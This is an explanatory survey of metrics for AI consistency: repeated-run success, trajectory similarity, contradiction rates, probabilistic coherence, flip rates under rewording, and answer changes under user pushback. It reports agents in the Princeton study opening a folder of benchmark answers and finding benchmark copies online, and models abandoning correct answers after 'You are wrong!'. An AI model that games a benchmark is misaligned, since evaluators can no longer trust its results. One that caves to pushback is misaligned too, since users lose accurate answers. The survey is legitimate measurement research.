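Agents often produce something that a program can check, such as a changed booking or working code, so researchers usually don't need to match texts. But each run contains many steps, and a small early difference can lead to a completely different result. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, while Doubao scored 0.10 all three times. The paper attributes the swings to early decisions whose effects accumulate, and reports the most variation on complex tasks that involve several applications. *Identical Runs, Different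 Results* (2026), a larger study of coding agents with ten runs on each of 500 tasks, likewise traced the divergence between runs to the first few percent of their tokens.

A benchmark's total score can hide this variation, because two runs can have the same total while succeeding on different tasks. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation problems, reports three complete runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The standard deviation between runs was 0.065 for the pass rate on easy tasks and smaller for the other results. To measure variation on individual tasks, the paper also counts the tasks that the model solved in at least one run and those it solved in all three.

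Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*. For an agent that succeeds on 4 of 5 runs, the best estimate of *p* is 0.8. With that estimate, its chance of at least one success in five further runs is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 0.999, while its chance of five successes in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

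The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether someone can check the results. A programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works benefits from a high pass@k. An airline whose agent handles refunds gets one attempt per customer, so it needs a high pass^k.

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. The formula comes from dividing the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), by its maximum of 0.25 and subtracting that from 1. For 4 successes in 5 runs, outcome consistency is 0.6², or 0.36. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

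| Chance that a run succeeds | Outcome consistency | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.36 | >0.99 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.67 | <0.01 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agents with the same average success rate can get different scores. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores 0.04, while one that always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1.

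Four successes and one failure give an outcome consistency of 0.36, but this isn't the share of runs that agree: 6 of the 10 pairs of runs have the same result, so pairwise agreement is 0.60. Outcome consistency also tends to be too high when there are few runs. If an agent succeeds on a task half the time, its true consistency is 0, but five runs can't split evenly, so the measured score is never 0 and averages 0.20 over many sets of five.

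Older results aren't comparable with newer ones because Rabanser and colleagues corrected the formula. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the original version divided an estimate of variance meant for small samples by *p*(1 − *p*). With five runs, this ratio is always 1.25 unless every run has the same result. Subtracting it from 1 gave a negative number, which the software replaced with 0, so a 4–1 split and a 3–2 split both scored 0. The old score was in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

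### Differences in an agent's steps and costs

Two successful runs can reach the same result through different actions. This matters more to an auditor checking what an agent did than to someone who wants only the answer. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure two kinds of consistency between trajectories, the sequences of actions in each run. Distributional consistency compares how often each type of action occurs, and sequential consistency also compares their order.

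The distributional score is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between two runs. This divergence is 0 when the runs use each type of action in the same proportions and 1 when they have no types in common. The sequential score is 1 minus the average edit distance, with each distance first divided by the length of the longer sequence. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other.

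Suppose one agent run performs the actions search, read, search, calculate, and another performs search, search, read, calculate. Both runs use each action in the same proportion, so distributional consistency is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of a possible four, so sequential consistency is 0.5.

The 15 agents on the tracker's leaderboard score between 0.77 and 0.90 for distributional consistency and between 0.58 and 0.78 for sequential consistency. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern, in which agents choose similar actions but vary the order, and see it as a sign of weak planning.

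Some of the gap may come from the formulas. For example, one run might be search, read, search, read and another search, search, search, read. They differ only in that a search has replaced a read, which is a change in what the agent did, but distributional consistency is 0.95 and sequential consistency is 0.75. Princeton's *Methodology*, which predates the correction to outcome consistency, gives a version of the distributional formula that takes the square root of the divergence. With that version, distributional consistency would be 0.78, close to the sequential score of 0.75.

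Both scores also leave out differences between actions of the same type. Two web searches count as the same action even if one is for train times and the other for hotels. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) proposes comparing the meaning of agents' actions turn by turn, which could show where runs separate and whether they come back together. The paper presents this as an alternative to pass^k, which measures only whether all the runs succeeded.

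Resource consistency measures how much an agent's use of resources varies between runs. For each resource, such as cost, time or the number of actions, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation by the mean. The score is *e*^(−*v*), where *v* is the average of these ratios. For example, an agent that costs $1 on half its runs and $3 on the other half has a mean cost of $2 and a standard deviation of $1, so its ratio is 0.5 and its score for cost alone is 0.61.

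The agents on the leaderboard score between 0.68 and 0.81 for resource consistency. A score of 0.70 means that resource use typically varies by about 36% of its average, which would make a budget hard to set. However, *Methodology* counts running time and the delay on each call as resources, and both depend partly on how busy the provider's servers are. The published paper describes resource consistency as measured only on successful runs, while *Methodology* includes failed runs, which may use few resources because the agent gave up early.

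### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark that require web browsing, calculation or reading files. A second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates conversations with customers who want to change a flight or get a refund. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted each task five times.

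Their main conclusion is that accuracy has risen much faster than reliability, an overall score that includes consistency, robustness to changes such as rewording, and how well agents predict their own success. Consistency was among the parts that improved least. Agents often failed on tasks they had solved in another run, and newer models didn't always do better on both benchmarks. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than their predecessors.

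Outcome consistency alone looks somewhat better on the leaderboard. The four agents with accuracy above 74% score between 0.81 and 0.87, and the next ten score between 0.55 and 0.73. The least accurate agent, which succeeds 16.7% of the time, scores 0.80. Some of this pattern follows from the formula, because an agent with average accuracy *a* can't have an outcome consistency below (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0 at 50%. So the best agents do score higher, but their scores aren't evidence of progress separate from accuracy.

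Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and therefore vary more. Another possible reason is that small models fail every time on tasks that are too hard for them, which counts as perfect consistency. Rabanser and colleagues give this explanation for some models that were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions. Comparing large and small models only on tasks that both sometimes solve would help separate the two explanations.

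*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting the opposite, that consistency on repeated tasks tends to rise with accuracy. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because accuracy and outcome consistency rise together among agents that succeed on most tasks, while among agents that usually fail, a little more success can make the results less consistent. The relationship a study finds may depend mainly on how hard its tasks are for the models it tests.

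Temperature also complicates the comparison between types of model. Rabanser and colleagues set it to 0 where they could, but the six reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, didn't allow this and ran at their default settings. Random sampling therefore adds to the variation in those six models but shouldn't in most of the others. Rabanser and colleagues also note that agents may be less consistent in products that run at a higher temperature.

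Each benchmark used only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. A different scaffold could change the results considerably, as the Princeton team's audit shows. The GAIA scaffold lacked a component for reading spreadsheets, so the agent failed every task that included an Excel file. Failing such a task five times in a row would have given the agent a perfect consistency score, even though the scaffold caused the failures. The scaffold also left the answers in a folder that the agent could open, and some agents found copies of the benchmark online. The Princeton team fixed these faults for the final paper and plans to repeat the tests with Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, two scaffolds that programmers already use.

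## Contradiction rates

A contradiction rate is the share of compared statements, pairs or prompts that contain a contradiction. Researchers have to name the unit, because the same outputs can give very different rates depending on which unit they count. A contradiction means that at least one of the statements is false, whereas two runs of an agent can take different steps and both be right.

### How to compute a contradiction rate

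The first step is to split the text into claims. "The museum opened in 1904 and is free on Sundays" contains two claims, and another sentence might contradict only one of them. A program or a model usually does this, often writing each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (the museum; opened in; 1904).

The next step is to choose which claims to compare. An answer with 40 claims has 780 possible pairs, and most of them are about unrelated things. If a classifier wrongly labels 1% of the 780 pairs as contradictions, it will report about eight contradictions that don't exist. Researchers therefore tend to compare only claims about the same subject.

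Comparing claims in pairs misses contradictions that arise only when three or more claims are combined. In "Half the budget goes on staff, a third on rent and a quarter on equipment", no two claims conflict, but the three shares add up to more than the whole budget. *ReportLogic* (2026), an evaluation of research reports written by models, describes similar failures, in which each figure looks reasonable but the figures together break a constraint on the whole report.

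An entailment classifier or a model judge then labels each pair. The classifier returns a probability of contradiction for each pair, and researchers have to decide how to combine these probabilities. *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares an answer with several altered versions of each claim and keeps the highest probability. Under this rule, adding versions raises the chance of a false alarm. If each version independently has a 5% chance of triggering one, ten versions have about a 40% chance of triggering at least one.

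A judge needs a written definition of a contradiction. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) counts two passages as contradictory only if they concern the same thing under the same conditions, at the same time and by the same way of measuring, and the response still presents both as valid. Without these conditions, a judge could count "the shop opens at nine" and "the shop opens at ten" as a contradiction when one refers to weekdays and the other to Sundays. It could also penalise a response for correcting itself. *TVIR* (2026), which has a judge count the contradictions in research reports, tells it to ignore faulty citations, harmless changes in terminology, and whether the claims are true.

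### How the unit changes the number

The last step is to divide by the number of units, such as pairs of answers or prompts. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question ten times, saying "yes" seven times and "no" three times. Each "yes" contradicts each "no", so 21 of the 45 pairs are contradictory, a rate of 0.47. If the unit is the prompt, the rate is 1, because the only prompt produced contradictory answers.

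For yes/no answers, the contradiction rate per pair is 1 minus pairwise agreement. This doesn't hold when answers can differ without conflicting. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has models turn a written requirement into a logical formula five times and reports the share of pairs that are equivalent. Subtracting that share from 1 doesn't necessarily give the contradiction rate, because two formulas that aren't equivalent can both be true, as with "the alarm sounds within five seconds" and "the alarm sounds within ten seconds".

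The earlier example of cooked rice has more possible units. Four of the ten outputs contradicted three others about reheating, and the remaining three didn't mention it:

| Unit | Count | Contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of outputs | 12 of 45 | 0.27 |
| Pairs in which both outputs mention reheating | 12 of 21 | 0.57 |
| Outputs that contradict at least one other | 7 of 10 | 0.70 |
| Prompts with any contradiction | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |

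Like total agreement, the contradiction rate per prompt depends on the number of runs. If a model gives its minority answer 10% of the time, the chance that *N* runs include both answers is 1 − 0.9^*N* − 0.1^*N*. This chance is 0.18 with two runs, 0.65 with ten and 0.88 with twenty. The expected share of contradictory pairs is 0.18 in all three cases, so it is the better measure for comparing studies with different numbers of runs.

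### Contradictions inside one response

The longer a text is, the more chances it has to contradict itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words from 2,000 prompts. Their checker, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, scans each story for passages likely to conflict, compares them in pairs, and records a quotation from both sides of each contradiction. They report the number of errors per story and also the number per 10,000 words, which they call consistency error density. These are some of the results, all for models from 2025 or earlier:

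| Model | Average words per story | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| Grok 4 | 2,765 | 0.19 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o tied on errors per story, but GPT-4o's stories were about a seventh as long, far shorter than the prompts asked for. GPT-4o therefore made about six times as many errors per word.

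Li and colleagues calculate density, the number of errors per 10,000 words, for each story and then average the results, so errors in short stories count for more. One error adds 10 to the density of a 1,000-word story but only 1 to that of a 10,000-word story. Dividing Claude's average number of errors by its average story length would give 0.41 per 10,000 words instead of 0.52.

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted inconsistencies. The checker found 550 of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists, who earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days, found only 171. Judges are usually measured against careful human reading, but the novelists read too hurriedly to provide a good standard. If the checker does equally well on unplanted contradictions, the true rates are about 1.6 times those in the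 table (0.88 divided by 0.55).

The checker's 19 types of error include some that aren't strictly contradictions, such as shifts in style and abandoned plot lines. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the checker also can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate surprise ending.

The two sides of a contradiction were often far apart. For errors about geography, the average gap was 31% of the story's length, or around 2,800 words in a story of 9,000. A checker that read a few pages at a time would miss many of these, but a judge that reads a long story all at once also misses some. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) reports that when a judge reads 50,000 or 100,000 words at once, the number of contradictions it lists grows much more slowly than the story, because it can't list them all. The measured density of contradictions then falls as the story gets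 longer, even if the writing is no more consistent. The paper instead has the judge look for errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words, while checking each one against everything before it.

Error density can be lower in longer texts for reasons other than the judge missing errors. *ConWriter* (2026) found that some models had fewer errors per 10,000 words in 12,000-word stories than in 3,000-word ones, and notes that a coherent long story can spread a small number of errors over more words.

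Judges need context to detect some contradictions in conversations. For example, whether "Yes, both of them" contradicts an earlier reply depends on what "both" refers to. *VISTA* (2025) tested a method that breaks replies into claims and checks each one. The test used 250 dialogues with a contradiction and 250 without. Without the full dialogue, the method's F1 score, which combines the share of contradictions found with the share of reported contradictions that are real, was as low as 1.6 out of 100. Adding the dialogue raised the score by 9.3 points (GPT-4o) to 61.2 points (GPT-5), mostly because the models found contradictions they had missed.

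Even with the full text, some cases are hard to judge. To test judges, *RankJudge* (2026) creates conversations in which the assistant calls something the "primary factor" and, a few turns later, "one of several factors". Both can be true, so a strict definition would not count this as a contradiction. But a user deciding which factor to deal with first has received different advice.

### Contradictions between repeated responses

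Other contradictions never appear in the text that a user reads. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) looked for them by having a model write a sentence again from the same point in a text. Four models of the time described 30 topics from Wikipedia, and software extracted the subject, relation and object of each claim in every sentence. The model then received the text before that sentence, along with the claim's subject and relation but not its object, and wrote a new sentence that supplied the object.

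In one example, ChatGPT first wrote that the computer scientist William Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, and then that he was born in 1960. He was born in 1957, so both sentences were wrong.

Mündler and colleagues labelled the pairs by hand. The share of sentences that contradicted at least one of their new versions ranged from 15.7% for GPT-4 to 22.9% for Vicuna-13B, with ChatGPT at 17.7%. These rates compare sentences with their new versions, so they don't measure how often sentences within the same description contradicted each other. The rates also depend on sentence length in claims, because a sentence with more claims has more chances to count as contradictory. Sentences contained 1.6 claims on average.

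The rates are much older than today's models, but the study's test of different prompts is still useful. For ChatGPT, the way of requesting the second sentence had an enormous effect:

| How ChatGPT wrote the second sentence | Sentences with a contradiction |
|---|---|
| Rephrase the first sentence | 0.2% |
| Continue the text from the same point | 5.1% |
| Write questions about the first sentence, then answer them | 10.3% |
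| Fill in the missing object | 17.7% |

In a rephrasing task, the model is given its first answer and told to keep the meaning, so contradictions are rare. A free continuation often moves on to another subject and so doesn't contradict the first answer. The contradiction rate in this kind of study therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

When Mündler and colleagues raised the temperature for the original descriptions from 0 to 1, the share of sentences that a judge flagged as contradictory stayed between 16.6% and 18.3%. Random sampling can't explain the contradictions at temperature 0, because ChatGPT also wrote the second sentences at that temperature. The second prompt differs from the first, so the measure probably reflects sensitivity to wording as much as variation between identical runs.

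The choice of judge can also change the measured rate. When ChatGPT judged its own pairs, it found 83% of the contradictions and 84% of its reports were correct, so misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out in the total. Vicuna-13B found only 25% of the contradictions, although 90% of its reports were correct. Vicuna's uncorrected labels would have put ChatGPT's rate at about 5% instead of 17.7%.

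### Answers to logically linked questions

A researcher can also look for contradictions by asking different questions whose answers constrain each other. The simplest case is a statement and its negation. If a model completes both "The capital of Australia is" and "The capital of Australia is not" with "Canberra", the two statements contradict each other.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that models often give the same answer to a prompt and its negation. When the original answer was correct, negating the prompt changed it in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, depending on the model. Models also tended to give one particular answer more often to negated prompts, and they changed their answer much less often when the original was already that one. Part of the problem may therefore be a strong bias towards one word rather than a failure to process "not".

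The second question can also be about the model's own output. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) has a model produce something that meets a criterion, then asks the same model in a separate call whether the output meets it. For example, a model might write a sentence with a metaphor and then answer that the sentence has none. The consistency rate is the share of tests in which the two answers agree, so 1 minus that rate is a contradiction rate per test.

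Three or more answers can contradict each other as a set even when any two of them are consistent, as when a model puts event A before B, B before C, and C before A. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models for such contradictions on sets of 20 events and on the locations of US cities and states. They asked about each pair in both orders, then arranged the items in the order that seemed to fit the answers best and counted the answers that conflicted with that order. Finding the best possible order would take too long, so they used an approximation that can overstate the number of conflicts.

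On one set of events, DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself on 3.7% of pairs, GPT-4o on 4.2%, o4-mini on 14.7% and the small Llama-3-8B on 23.9%. No model was fully consistent on every set. Lin and colleagues divide by the number of pairs, which is 190 for twenty events, but the model sees each pair twice and so answers 380 questions. GPT-4o's 4.2% corresponds to eight reversed answers, or 2.1% of all its answers.

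Lin and colleagues' tests on a fictional family tree measure error rates rather than contradiction rates. Each model received enough information to work out every relationship, so the researchers compared its answers with the correct ones. Error rates ranged from 2.0% for o4-mini to 84.3% for DeepSeek-V2.

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) examines the probabilities that models give to possible answers. In all three model families it tested, consistency on chains of this kind often fell as models got larger.

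Preferences can also form cycles, as when a model judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large dataset of preferences between long answers, the rate of such cycles was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. A judge that decided each preference by coin toss would form a cycle 25% of the time, so Gemini 2.5's rate is more than half of what chance would produce.

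The denominator also changes the rate expected by chance. *LFQA-HP-1M* treats a set of three answers as untestable if B beats both A and C, because no result between A and C could then complete a cycle. Once those sets are excluded, choosing winners by coin toss would produce cycles in 33% of the remaining sets.

A cycle can also come from combining runs that are each consistent. Suppose a model ranks three charities as A, B, C in one run, B, C, A in the next and C, A, B in the third. It ranks A above B in two of the three runs, B above C in two, and C above A in two. The majority preferences form a cycle even though every run has a clear order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that much of the apparent incoherence in models' preferences may arise this way. To check for this, researchers need to look for cycles within each run before pooling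 the results.

### Probabilities that cannot fit together

If a model gives a 0.7 probability that it will rain tomorrow and, in another run, a 0.5 probability that it won't, the two add up to 1.2 instead of 1. One way to measure this inconsistency is to treat the probabilities as prices for bets that each pay 1.00 if they win. Someone who buys both bets pays 1.20 and is certain to get back only 1.00. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that stated probabilities are consistent with one another exactly when no Dutch book is possible, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies his theorem to language models.

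The size of the loss that a Dutch book guarantees depends on the size of the bets, so *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) records only whether a Dutch book exists. It tests whether a model gives the same probability to one event under two descriptions, gives a broader event at least as much probability as a narrower one it includes, and gives an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 1.

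To compare degrees of inconsistency, a researcher has to fix the betting rules. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) divide the guaranteed profit by the total stake. In the rain example, a trader sells both bets with a stake of 0.50 each, receives 0.60 and pays out 0.50, for a profit of 0.10.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a market whose prices move as the trader bets. If *p* and *q* are the stated probabilities of an event and its opposite, the trader's profit is −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)), which is 0.043 for the rain example. This formula penalises discrepancies more heavily when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.10, and 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.90. Both totals are off by 0.10, but the profit is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

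Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01. They took questions from forecasting websites and news articles, had software build sets of logically related questions, and put each question to the model separately. These are some of the failure rates for o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024:

| Check | Rule | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
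| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no more likely than Q | 27% | 18% |
| Conditional | P multiplied by "Q if P" equals "P and Q" | 41% | 66% |

o1-mini failed the negation check about as often as the paraphrase check, which only rewords the question, so its trouble with negation may have little to do with negation itself. Its lower failure rates on the consequence check don't show that it understood implication better, because that check allows a range of probabilities, while the others require an exact match.

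Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model received 60 days of a stock's returns and gave probabilities for 14 overlapping events, such as a next-day fall of more than a certain size. In one set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to either one, although the first two add up to 0.7833. Average profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in forecast accuracy.

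GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs on 95% of questions, and averaging its answers across runs reduced the inconsistency only slightly. High agreement between repeated answers therefore does not rule out contradictions between answers to different questions. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the inconsistency nearly disappeared, so a test that puts linked questions together may miss contradictions that arise when different users ask them separately.

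The guaranteed profit also depends on the number of questions. Adding an event can never reduce this profit, since the trader can ignore the event, and may create a new opportunity to profit. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if both answered the same questions.

### Low rates from saying less

Vague answers almost never contradict each other, because a statement like "results may vary in some circumstances" conflicts with almost nothing. Dividing the number of contradictions by word count or sentence count doesn't correct for this, since a long answer can be vague throughout. It is better to report how many specific claims each answer contains and how many pairs of claims were close enough in subject to conflict. If a new version of a model halves its contradictions but also makes half as many specific claims, it may only have become less informative.

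Software that removes contradictions can have the same effect. Mündler and colleagues built a tool that rewrites a sentence to remove whatever conflicts with its second version. In the William Freeman example, it removed his date of birth and left only that he was born in the United States. The tool removed 89.5% of ChatGPT's contradictions and scored 100.8% for preserving information. But they count a sentence as informative if it produces no contradiction, however little it says, so deleting the date could improve this score.

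Probability checks have similar loopholes. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks. They also adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, which improved its results on those checks but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

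## Answers that change with wording, framing or pushback

When a model contradicts itself on two versions of a question, the different wording may have caused it, or the answer may have varied between runs anyway. Researchers try to distinguish these with a flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes after the prompt or conversation is altered in a way that should not matter.

### How to compute a flip rate

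A researcher runs each original prompt several times and takes the most common answer as the reference. She then makes one change, such as rewording the question, runs the new version, and counts the answers that differ from the reference. If 24 of 200 answers differ, the flip rate is 12%.

That number is hard to interpret without the noise floor, which is the number of answers that differ when she only repeats the original prompts. If that is also 22 of the 200, the rewording probably had almost no effect.

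Subtracting the floor from the flip rate gives the effect of the rewording only if both rates count the same thing, and they may not. Suppose a model gives its usual answer in 90% of runs and one other answer in the rest. Three runs will disagree 27% of the time, but a new run will differ from their most common answer only about 12% of the time. A study that used the 27% as its floor for single-run flips would miss many real effects.

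Subtraction can also hide an effect when both rates count the same thing. Suppose a model says "yes" to certain questions in half of its runs. A new run will differ from the reference run about half the time, so the floor is 50%. If a rewording makes the model say "yes" every time, the flip rate is still about 50%, because the reference answer was "no" for about half of these questions. Subtracting the floor then leaves about zero. Comparing the share of "yes" answers under each wording would reveal the change.

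Flouro and Chadwick use greedy decoding, which avoids most of the noise. They write several paraphrases of each question and record the share that produce the most common answer. With ten paraphrases of each of 50 questions, that share averaged 44% on factual questions and 30% on arithmetic for a very small Qwen model. They note that the model gave its arithmetic answers in different formats, so some of the disagreement may be in the format rather than the numbers.

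### Moral dilemmas told in different ways

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared several kinds of change against a noise floor. They collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 altered versions of each post. Three had surface edits, such as an added sentence about the weather. Six had a persuasive cue, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". The other two changed the viewpoint. One retold the story in the third person, about "the main person", and the other kept the first person but removed the forum's slang.

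Four models judged every original three times and every altered version once, at temperature 0.4, which produced 129,156 judgments of altered posts. The reference was the verdict that at least two of the three original runs shared. The models are now old, so the differences between kinds of change are more useful than the rates themselves:

| Model | Surface edits | Persuasive cues | Changed viewpoint | Noise floor (three runs not identical) |
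|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the 7.5% flip rate for surface edits is within the models' self-disagreement range of 4% to 13%, while the 24.3% rate for viewpoint changes is clearly above it. The viewpoint result holds for every model. The surface result is weaker, because GPT-4.1 and Claude both had higher flip rates after surface edits than their own self-disagreement rates.

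The floors are also too high for this comparison, because they are based on how often three runs did not all agree, while the flip rates compare a single run with the reference. If the unstable posts alternate between two verdicts, a single repeat would differ from the reference between a third and two thirds as often as three runs would disagree. The floor would then be about 3% to 6% for the four models together, so surface edits probably had a small effect of their own.

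Surface edits moved verdicts about equally in each direction, as noise would, whereas changes of viewpoint moved them away from blaming one party and towards blaming everyone or no one. Across all the altered versions, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator was judged to be at fault at all, a difference that would matter to the person asking.

Persuasive cues sometimes backfired. In one post, the narrator questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. When an edit replaced the narrator's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator.

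#### Which verdicts flip

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested whether the verdicts that vary on repetition are the ones that flip after an edit. They ran 200 original posts 15 times each and correlated the normalised entropy of the verdicts with the flip rate. Their abstract gives correlations of 0.37 to 0.71, depending on the model. But if the run used as the reference also counts towards the entropy, one unusual verdict can raise both the entropy and the flip rate and inflate the correlation. They also kept one run aside as the reference and calculated entropy from the other 14, which gave lower but safer correlations, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek.

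They interpret the correlation as a sign that edits change the verdict in ambiguous cases, but those verdicts also change between runs without any edit. At an entropy of 0.4, their fitted curves predict flip rates of 35% to 55%. Fourteen runs that split 9–5 between two verdicts have about that entropy, and two runs of such a prompt, unedited, would disagree 46% of the time. At an entropy of 0.05, repetition alone would change only a few percent of verdicts, yet the curves predict flip rates of 15% to 25%. So the effect of the edits is easiest to see on posts where repeated runs nearly always agreed.

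#### Changes to the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the instructions instead of the story for a sample of 1,200 original and altered posts. The usual prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. One alternative reversed that order, and another moved the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message in which developers tell a model how to respond. On average, verdicts matched between any two of these three structured formats 67.6% of the time. On the unaltered posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts. Four reasoning models also changed their verdicts in the same kind of test, with an overall flip rate of 19.4%.

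When the prompt contained only the post and no instructions, 55% of verdicts on unaltered posts differed from those under the usual prompt. Some of this difference is labelling error, because another model had to infer each verdict from free-form advice. In a check on 59 responses, that model agreed with one human rater only 48% of the time and with the other only 56%.

The paper concludes that the format of the prompt matters more than changes to the story, but the sample makes this comparison unfair. The sample contained equal numbers of posts for each of the four main verdicts. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. The sample therefore had a larger share of unstable cases than the full collection, which the 7.5% and 24.3% came from.

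#### Whether the retold stories were equivalent

Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts. Both judged that all 100 preserved the central conflict, and 94 passed every check with both reviewers. One reviewer found unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8, but only one post was on both lists. This agreement was no better than chance, so the audit can't rule out subtle changes in the stories.

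The change of viewpoint also came with different instructions and answer labels. Models judged the originals using the forum's abbreviations, but the third-person versions using labels about whether "the main person" was at fault. Since new instructions alone can flip many verdicts, some of the 24.3% may be unrelated to viewpoint. The first-person version adds to this suspicion because its narrator still says "I", yet it flipped 21.3% of verdicts, not far below the 27.3% for the third-person version.

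Even a perfect third-person retelling might give a reader a legitimate reason to change a verdict. People who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out facts that make them look bad, so a careful reader may discount a first-person account, while the same events in the third person read like a neutral report. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a new viewpoint can affect how intentional an action seems. Asking people to judge both versions would show whether human verdicts shift in the same way. Testing a first-person paraphrase that changed as many words would show how much any full rewrite changes verdicts. Yang and colleagues recommend this kind of second baseline.

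### Pushback after an answer

A follow-up message from the user can change a model's answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for this problem, cites a 2023 experiment in which asking "Are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven classification tasks. The share of changed answers doesn't by itself measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to users, because some of the changes may be corrections.

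To separate the two, a researcher needs questions with known answers and two rates: the share of right answers that the model abandons and the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, recorded both kinds of change for 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They work at TELUS Digital, a technology services company. Each model answered a question and then received one of two replies:

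| Model | User's reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | "Are you sure?" | 2 of 169 (1%) | 7 of 31 (23%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | "You are wrong!" | 14 of 169 (8%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "Are you sure?" | 9 of 131 (7%) | 10 of 69 (14%) |
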